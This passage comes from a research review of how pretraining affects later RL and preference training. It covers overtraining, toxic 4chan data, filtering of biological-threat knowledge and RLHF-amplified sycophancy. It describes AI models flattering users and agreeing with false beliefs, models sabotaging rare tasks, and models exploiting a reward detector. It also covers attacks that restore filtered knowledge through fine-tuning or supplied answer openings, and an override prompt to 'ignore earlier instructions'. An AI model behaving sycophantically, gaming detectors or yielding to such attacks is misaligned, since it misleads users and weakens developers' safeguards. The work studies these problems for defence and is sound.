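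To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Qu fine-tuned several copies of three small language models in different ways, then applied the same RL to each copy. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

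| Fine-tuning before RL | Accuracy on F alone / G alone | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 97% / 0% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.8% |

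The model that had mastered both operations separately gained nothing from RL. After it was fine-tuned on 100 examples that combined them, the same RL raised its score by 39 points. This interaction holds however the scores are scaled, so it is clearer than the one in chess. But the earlier training stage here was fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that two later stages complement each other and only suggests that pretraining works the same way.

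Solution support seems to matter most in Qu's framework. The copy trained on F and 300 combined examples improved under RL even though it still couldn't perform G alone, and Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what support predicts. The importance of support also follows almost directly from the training method, which depends on some attempts succeeding.

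RL can teach a skill even when the model very rarely succeeds at it beforehand. One of the other models, Gemma-3-1B, never solved a test problem in 64 attempts after learning F and G separately, but RL raised its average score to 48%. Qu then checked the training problems and found that, before RL, the model had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. Such rare successes might explain why RL taught combinations in the experiment by Yuan and co-workers but not in *Select and Improve*. They also make "sharpening" and "discovery" hard to distinguish, because turning a success that occurs once in tens of thousands of attempts into a reliable skill fits either description.

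### When longer pretraining does harm

More pretraining can sometimes make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version with the most pretraining, 3 trillion tokens, was the best. Afterward, it did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

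"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes the worse results that can follow longer pretraining to growing sensitivity. In smaller models pretrained for the study, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (which controls the size of each update). Longer pretraining improves the base model, but eventually the damage from later changes grows faster than the improvement.

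Springer and colleagues also derive this pattern for a simple linear network, which learns the strongest features of its data first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but it also increases the error caused by noise by at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of input dimensions and γ² is the variance of the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning each new one increases the noisy network's total error.

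The length of pretraining may not be the main cause in OLMo-1B. Its saved versions came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later versions also had lower learning rates. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined SmolLM3, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Fine-tuning caused a sudden increase in forgetting only in versions saved after the rate began to fall. They acknowledge that their evidence is partly correlational. Length seems to matter as well, because the small models of Springer and colleagues all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive.

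Other pretraining choices also affect the outcome. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, improved results after fine-tuning, and that the model that was best after pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes a training method that makes models less sensitive to later changes and tests it on models with 60 million parameters.

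Whether overtraining contradicts the chess law depends partly on how many tokens the models were trained on relative to their size. A common rule for making the best use of a pretraining budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The chess figures below are upper limits, calculated from the experiment's largest token count and compute budget.

| Models | Tokens per parameter | Later training | Effect of more pretraining |
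|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 680 million parameters (Shen and colleagues) | at most about 24 | Fine-tuning, then RL | Larger gains from RL |
| Chess, 20 million parameters (Shen and colleagues) | at most about 2,500 | Fine-tuning, then RL | Larger gains from RL |
| Mathematics, about 1 billion parameters (Shen and colleagues) | about 7 to 135 | Fine-tuning, then RL | Larger gains from RL |
| OLMo models, 7 billion parameters (Springer and colleagues) | up to about 430 | Instruction tuning | No overtraining found |
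| OLMo-1B (Springer and colleagues) | about 2,300 to 3,000 | Instruction tuning | Worse final model |
| Web text, 30 million parameters (Springer and colleagues) | about 130 to 4,300 | Fine-tuning on various tasks | Often worse beyond some point |

The two language-model results don't conflict, because the mathematics model's pretraining stopped far short of the range in which OLMo-1B deteriorated. The smallest chess models may have come close to that range, but a chess token is not equivalent to a token of web text. Chess models also benefit more from additional data. In the fitted formulas for loss, the exponent on data is 0.68 for chess and about 0.28 for language.

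The two teams also measured different abilities. Shen and colleagues tested the skill that RL was training, while many of the losses in the overtraining experiments were in abilities that fine-tuning did not target. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on image tasks but made it forget more of its other abilities. Greater sensitivity could explain both effects, since a model that changes more easily learns new tasks and loses old skills faster. It can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions when that was the skill being trained. Springer and colleagues did not test RL, so these experiments don't show whether the chess slope would eventually turn downwards.

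### From capabilities to dispositions

Nearly every chess game contains some information about which moves are good, so training on more games improves a model's play. More web text may contain more flattery, more criticism of flattery, or both, so it has no such consistent effect on a disposition. Shen and colleagues varied the amount of text, whereas Tice and colleagues kept the amount nearly constant and varied what it contained about AI. The chess law therefore gives no reason to expect that longer pretraining will make a model respond better to safety training.

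The dependence on sampling should apply to dispositions too, because RL rewards and penalises skills and habits in the same way. If a model has a common habit, such as flattering users in 40% of conversations, it already gives honest answers in the rest, so RL has plenty of good behaviour to strengthen. But RL has few chances to penalise rare misbehaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 100,000, an RL stage the size of Olmo 3's, with about 717,000 answers, would contain only about seven examples, and none if the sabotage occurred only in situations missing from the training tasks.

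The same mechanism can amplify a difference in capability and offset a difference in disposition. When two models each solve a hard puzzle less than half the time, the better one produces more groups with mixed results, so the gap in percentage points can widen. With an unwanted habit such as flattery, the model that flatters more produces more mixed groups and so gets more correction. RL can therefore complement pretraining in chess and still compensate for bad habits.

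If long pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive, safety training might take effect faster, and later training on something else might undo it faster. This is only a conjecture for dispositions, because Springer and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, not honesty or harmlessness.

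## Can unwanted material in pretraining make later correction more effective?

A model learns to write the kind of text it reads, so developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and unneeded personal data. But in experiments reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), toxicity filters made a model worse at recognising toxic text as well as less likely to write it. If later training relies on that recognition, filtering could produce a base model that behaves better but is harder to correct.

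### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with models of about 1 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same clean text, about 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. Because the clean text stayed fixed, the toxic posts did not displace good data, which could have made the models worse. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

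Li and colleagues tried four ways of reducing toxicity. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased text. The second was steering, which changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) but not its weights. Steering finds directions in the activations that separate toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes. They steered 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, at three strengths. The other two methods were SFT on general instruction data and DPO on a general set of preference comparisons.

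The team tested the models on 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets. Toxigen contains harmless and hostile statements about demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations. A classifier scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. The table shows the average scores on Toxigen.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan | Fall, clean text only | Fall, with 10% 4chan |
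|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | – | – |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | 9.28 | 20.43 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.13 | 11.88 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.54 | 22.05 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 5.10 | 33.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 21.58 | 46.87 |

Before any correction, the 4chan model scored 8.10 points worse than the clean one (lower is better). After DPO, the 4chan model's score had fallen by 22.05 points and the clean model's by 2.54, a difference of 19.51 points, which left the 4chan model 11.41 points better. After SFT, the scores had fallen by 11.88 and 2.13 points, a difference of 9.75, which left the 4chan model only 1.65 points better. With two seeds per mixture, a lead that small could be chance. If the team ran DPO on models that had already been through SFT, as developers usually do, then DPO itself lowered the 4chan model's score by 10.17 points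 and the clean model's by 0.41.

The pattern was the same on Real Toxicity Prompts. DPO lowered the 4chan model's score from 46.08 to 13.02 and the clean model's from 31.15 to 29.67.

Under DPO, the 4chan model's average fell further than the clean model's, and this doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The clean model fell from 41.40 to 38.86, while the 4chan model started higher and ended lower, so its fall is larger on any scale that keeps the averages in the same order. A pull towards a common level from identical training would close the gap between the models but not reverse it. DPO also used the same fixed comparisons for both models, so the 4chan model didn't get extra correction by misbehaving more, as it would in RL.

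It is less certain that toxicity caused the effect. 4chan posts are also short, informal and conversational, and the models trained on them had more training text in total. A control group trained on polite forum posts would have helped isolate the role of toxicity.

Unlike early investment in the economists' model, the early data made behaviour worse, but it still made later correction more effective. This makes sense if the toxic posts gave the model both a habit of writing toxic text and an ability to recognise it, and if later training can use that ability to suppress the habit.

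### Entangled features

Li and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. A model seems to represent many concepts, or features, as directions in the space of its activations. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and some features overlap. The team defines the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

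Each v is a vector of length 1, so the overlap is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for directions on the same line. If someone steers a model 5 units away from toxicity, a feature with an overlap of 0.8 also moves 4 units, while one with an overlap of 0.2 moves only 1. Suppressing toxicity should therefore do less damage to other features when it is less entangled with them.

To test whether more data reduces entanglement, the team trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial sequences. Three processes each cycled through the same four symbols by a different rule. This gave 12 features, but the network's internal state had only four dimensions. For N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), or 0.43 here. The team varied how much data one process supplied and trained ten networks on each mixture. When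 that process was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. By analogy, a model that rarely sees toxic text may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps heavily with more common concepts.

For the language models, the team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate toxic from harmless text using the activations of one attention head. Average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. But the 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and steering uses only the best heads. Among the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, the team counted about 11 toxic ones for the 4chan model and 6 for the clean model.

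This is indirect evidence, because a probe can become more accurate without the feature becoming less entangled. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support for the link with frequency. It found that the more often the two terms in a fact, such as France and Paris, appeared together in pretraining, the more cleanly linear the model's representation of their relation was. But that result concerns facts, and toxicity is a much vaguer concept.

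### Too much toxic text, and what correction costs

The benefit has a limit. The Toxigen scores after SFT and DPO were lowest with 15% 4chan and rose again at 20%.

| Share of 4chan | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 |

With steering, the best share of toxic data was 10%. The base models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share rose, so something other than recognition must explain why toxicity rose again above 10%. Perhaps the tendency to write toxic text eventually grows faster than the ability to control it. The best share probably depends on model size and the amount of data, so the 10% figure can't be assumed to hold for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

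The toxic text did little harm to general ability. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data. But guessing would score 25%, so these models had little general ability for the toxic text to harm.

Correction had a clearer side effect, which was higher loss on ordinary web text. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models. Strong steering raised it by 0.28 in the clean model, from 2.60 to 2.88, and by 0.61 in the 4chan model, from 2.62 to 3.23. The strong-steering result counts against the entanglement account, which predicts that steering of the same strength should do less damage in the 4chan model.

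The 4chan model needed much weaker steering, however. With weak steering it scored 16.25 on Toxigen at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model with medium steering scored 28.31 at a loss of 2.72. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly disappeared at higher steering strengths, where the 4chan model scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. So toxic pretraining data improved the trade-off between toxicity and fluency, but not in every comparison.

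The team also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to extract harmful answers. Without steering, about 80% of attacks succeeded against each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. This 7.5-point difference is weak evidence that the 4chan data made steering more effective, because the margin of error with 200 attacks per model is about 10 points.

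### When removal works

The best evidence for filtering comes from research on dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. They tested the models on harmless facts from neighbouring topics to avoid working with dangerous material. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

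The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Even after 10,000 steps, these models resisted relearning it better than models protected only by post-training. Earlier post-training safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but had no effect on what the filtered models knew.

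Filters mistakenly remove some useful text and keep some unwanted text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited such filters. Its annotators warned that removing certain passages would lose health information or political viewpoints, while the filters let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

### When removal backfires

Removing examples of bad conduct has worked less well. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of those pages. After the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, the models almost never complied with harmful requests. Differences in compliance appeared only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

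| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten pages kept the information and explained why the content was harmful. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. Maini and colleagues conclude that "Safety is not about censorship". Only the first two rows isolate the effect of removal, and they differ by 5 points. The larger gains came from text that directly taught good conduct, so they don't show that a model needs to read raw abuse.

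In the follow-up study by Sam and colleagues, models that read only safe text throughout pretraining were the least safe base models under ordinary sampling. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that had the rewritten pages and refusals from the start. These models were not the safest under ordinary sampling, but they were with a search procedure that uses the model's own predictions to discard continuations likely to be unsafe. The ability to tell safe from harmful text may therefore help only if the later method uses it. This would also explain why the toxic posts in the 4chan experiment helped steering much more than they helped SFT, since steering acts directly on the model's representation of toxicity.

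### Knowledge and conduct

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results are compatible. Precise knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. But being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare facts. A model can pick up this behaviour from almost any large body of text, so filtering can't remove it, and the model may need to recognise it in order to avoid it. The 4chan experiment fits this view, because even the model trained only on clean text scored 41.40 on Toxigen. Tice and colleagues suggest that the best approach may sometimes be to add documents about well-behaved AI, put discussion of misbehaviour in context and filter harmful content selectively.

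*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests more directly whether a model needs to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from pretraining, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding only the medical tokens. They then trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model pretrained with medical tokens hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model pretrained without medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

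Rathi and Radford attribute the difference from toxicity to what the model has to recognize. After token filtering, medical words are unfamiliar, and a model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words in a hostile arrangement, and a model needs to have seen such text to recognize it. Rathi and Radford also found, as this explanation predicts, that probes on the filtered models were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer therefore couldn't easily train such a model to refuse one subject and discuss the other.

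A model's willingness to help can still matter after dangerous knowledge is filtered out of its pretraining data. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a model with a search tool may not need the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

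Models can also infer forbidden knowledge from permitted knowledge. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model is allowed to explain that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but it must not name a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure. They removed every statement of the second kind from one model's training data. After safety training, the model refused direct requests, but when an attacker supplied the opening of a compliant answer, it gave the forbidden information 30.6% of the time. Removing every mention of harmful effects reduced that rate to nearly zero but also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

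Skills may be even harder to filter out than facts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights and says it reduced the model's hacking skills. But hacking presumably also draws on general programming ability, which developers want to keep.

### Keeping the material but labelling it

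Developers can also keep unwanted text and mark it as unwanted. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled pretraining text with scores from a model of human preferences, so the language model learned to distinguish good text from bad and could produce the good kind. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback.

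Li, Chen and colleagues compared their 4chan models with models trained using two labelling methods. On Toxigen, the labelled models scored 22.02 and 18.99, better than the 4chan model after DPO, which scored 27.45. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the labelled models did much worse, scoring 28.32 and 30.09 against the 4chan model's 13.02. Neither approach is clearly better, but labelling doesn't require a developer to add abusive text to the training data.

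*Beyond Safe Data* inserts a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of pretraining text. Post-training then teaches the model to judge its own answers in the same way and stop if they become unsafe. In the artificial drug world, this reduced the supplied-opening attack's success rate to 7.6% and kept accuracy on legitimate questions at 75%. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real text, verdicts in both stages caught 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% when they appeared only in post-training. The early verdicts made the later training more effective without requiring extra toxic text.

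The method depends on the developer keeping control of the model. When the developer mixed a few safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 7%. Without those two measures, it was 79.5%. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can omit both measures, so recognition offers little protection in that case, and removing the knowledge in pretraining is the stronger defence where possible. *DETER* (2026) explores combining the two approaches by using the text a filter would discard to make the model harder to retrain on that subject.

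## When does preference training strengthen a tendency the base model already has?

In the 4chan experiment, the same DPO data lowered toxicity far more in one model than in the other. We can judge how unusual that is by comparing it with a standard mathematical result about perfect preference training. If a behaviour earns the same reward in two models, such training multiplies its odds by the same factor in both. Training can therefore seem to have specifically strengthened an existing tendency, even when it applied the same factor to both models.

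### The ideal case

RLHF usually rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Written out, this is the sum over all answers of

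π(y) × [r(y) − τ ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Because r(y) equals τ ln(e^(r(y)/τ)), the reward can move inside the logarithm. The bracket becomes −τ ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ))]. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ) over all answers, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z

Dividing by Z makes these probabilities add up to 1. The objective then becomes τ ln Z − τ × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is π*. Under π*, each answer's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/τ), where τ is the penalty strength. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

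Suppose that every flattering answer earns r₁ and every other answer earns r₀. Dividing the two probabilities cancels Z and leaves

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^((r₁ − r₀)/τ)

Training therefore adds the same amount, (r₁ − r₀)/τ, to every starting model's log-odds. If flattery earns 2.2τ more reward than other answers, training multiplies its odds by 9, and if it earns 2.2τ less, training divides them by 9. The table shows the effect on two models that flatter users 40% and 10% of the time before training.

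| | Model A | Model B | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 30 | 6 |
| Flattery rewarded | 86% | 50% | 36 | 6 |
| Flattery penalised | 7% | 1% | 6 | 6 |

In percentage points, rewarding flattery seems to amplify the difference between the models and penalising it seems to offset most of it, but the gap in log-odds stays at 1.8 throughout. Whether the gap widens in percentage points also depends on the size of the reward. It peaks at 42 points when the reward multiplies the odds of flattery by about 3.7. When the reward multiplies them by 100, the models reach 98.5% and 92%, only about 7 points apart.

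Supervised fine-tuning ideally makes a model reproduce the frequencies in its examples, wherever the model started. If 30% of the example answers flatter the user, both A and B should end at 30%, which erases the difference between them on the questions the examples cover. Ideal preference training would preserve all of that difference on the log-odds scale.

### Where practice departs from the ideal

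The formula applies to each prompt separately, so an average over many prompts may not follow it. Suppose model C always flatters on 40% of prompts and never on the rest. Another model that flatters 40% of the time on every prompt has the same average, but no finite reward can change C's, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity has no effect. A penalty that divides the odds of flattery by 9 would lower the second model's average to 7% and leave C's at 40%. Even ideal training can therefore reverse the order of two averages, and the average scores from the 4chan experiment don't show whether this contributed to the reversal there.

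Training also usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution. In the simplest case, a single parameter sets the log-odds of flattery, and each RL step follows the slope of the average reward. At first, the log-odds then move at a speed proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current rate of flattery. p(1 − p) starts at 0.24 for model A and 0.09 for model B, so A's log-odds move almost three times as fast. If training stops early, the gap between the models' log-odds widens when the reward favours flattery and narrows when it favours honesty.

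Rare answers are a harder problem for RL, which can't strengthen an answer that never appears in its samples. DPO avoids this because its pairs are fixed in advance, although the answers in them may be unlike anything the model would write. Some RL recipes, including Olmo 3's, also leave out the KL penalty. Without it, a fully optimised model would always give the answer with the highest reward, regardless of where it started. If an old tendency survives such training, the cause must be incomplete training, missing samples, or a reward that favours the tendency.

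Finally, developers learn the reward from a limited number of human comparisons, so it contains errors. It may also contain the annotators' biases, and the formula shows how strongly training can magnify them.

### Sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this reasoning to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They prove that ideal training makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with e^(r/τ) among the starting model's answers. In other words, agreeing answers must be overrepresented among those that earn a high reward. If each answer either agrees or doesn't, the change in the rate of agreement is

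p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) over the agreeing answers and the other answers, respectively. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by m₁/m₀.

The factor in the worked example is the same for two models only if m₁/m₀ is the same, and that ratio depends on the answers each model writes. The same reward function will push a model that agrees gracefully and corrects people clumsily more strongly towards agreement than a model with the opposite skills. Pretraining could therefore change the effect of preference training by changing how well the model writes each kind of answer, as well as how often.

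When the KL penalty is strong, whether training makes agreement more or less likely depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. When it is weak, a few very highly rewarded answers can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth gets 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, so at a penalty strength of 10, training raises the odds of agreement by about 4%. At a penalty strength of 1, training cuts those odds by more than four fifths, because the few highly rewarded corrections outweigh everything else. More preference training can therefore reverse a change instead of adding to it.

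Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the annotators. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the log-odds of an annotator preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. If annotators prefer the agreeing answer 55.5% of the time, its reward is 0.22 higher. With a penalty strength of 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of agreement by 9. A bias that would be hard to notice in the annotations can therefore raise a model's rate of agreement from 10% to 50%.

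Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if annotators' log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are positive on average. Both averages are taken over pairs with one answer of each kind. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. If nine in ten of them win 60% of the time and the tenth wins 1% of the time, they win 54% overall, but their average log-odds are negative. When the model fits imperfectly, the conclusion still holds if the annotators' bias is large compared with the error. It is less certain why annotators would have this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic models than independent annotators, since they are more likely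 to hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt.

The experiments test only part of this theory. The team took factual questions, added a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Three public reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The team used different instructions to produce the two sets, so the agreeing answers may have scored higher partly because of their encouraging style rather than their agreement.

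The next test used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others, as the theory implies. A public model trained with PPO, the usual RL algorithm for RLHF, was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned starting point. This result supports the theory less directly, because it is a single comparison and correction had earned the higher measured reward on most prompts. These tests all started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't show how much of the sycophancy came from pretraining.

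Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy, so far only theoretical, that subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt, τ ln(m₁/m₀), and prove that it produces the closest such model, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the worked example, the penalty would be 2.2τ and would return models A and B to exactly 40% and 10% agreement. This penalty therefore preserves whatever sycophancy pretraining left, and a developer who wants less has to penalise agreement more heavily. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

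### What each stage does to a model's opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during post-training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

SFT quickly shifted the answers toward the stance most common in the training data. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training. In Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Training on it raised the same model's probability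 of a supportive answer by 15 points and hardly changed its probability of a neutral one. The Qwen model's answers shifted in the same directions, which suggests that the data mattered more than the choice of base model.

The team then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference) with two popular preference datasets. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". That fits the results for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points. It fits less well for climate change, where support rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, more than Alpaca had changed support for immigration. Still, most changes were small, and the ideal formula can explain why. The better and worse answers in these datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in style, so no stance earned much more reward than another.

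To make the answers in each pair clearly different, Bhatia and colleagues generated one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as better, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which had been rare after SFT.

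They interpret this as DPO amplifying stances that SFT had already favoured. But a common stance would rise more than a rare one even if DPO pushed equally hard in both directions. If DPO multiplied the odds of each stance it trained towards by 9, a stance at 40% would rise to about 86%, while one at 10% would rise to 50%. They argue that DPO's training signal is strongest for answers the starting model is already likely to give. However, DPO's loss weights each pair by how far the probabilities have moved from their starting values, so all pairs have the same weight at the start of training. They also report that smaller values of DPO's penalty setting kept the model closer to its starting point, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. If so, training was probably far from the optimum.

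*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that shows the difference between SFT and preference training more clearly. It used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. The researchers varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% and trained three base models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by other methods (DPO and GRPO). GRPO is a form of RL that, like the RL used for Olmo 3, compares a group of answers with one another.

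On questions that the training data covered in different words, the finished models were more one-sided than their data. Averaged over the methods, their agreement with the majority group was 5 to 14 points further from an even split than the training mixture was. SFT alone also had this effect, and the paths ending in GRPO showed it least. On questions that the data didn't cover, the models shifted in the same direction but were usually less one-sided than the data. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they came close to the proportions in the data. "Amplification" here means exaggerating the training data, not widening a difference left by pretraining.

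Liu and colleagues then tried to remove an existing preference. They started with eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them to an even split, while DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started. The ideal case implies both results, because SFT imitates the balanced answers, while balanced preferences give neither side a higher reward. DPO reversed an extreme preference only when a clear majority of answers came from the other group.

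GRPO failed differently: some of the training paths that included it could not restore an even split with any mixture, even one made up entirely of the other group's answers. Training used no KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize these models for moving away from their earlier answers. The likely cause is sampling, since a model that almost always picks the same option seldom produces a group of samples with mixed rewards, which GRPO needs to learn.

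An even split can also hide differences in models' earlier training. When a prompt told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer, models that had been neutral after both training stages switched to that answer on 58% of the relevant questions. Models that had a clear preference after the first stage and returned to neutral in the second switched on only 5–7%.

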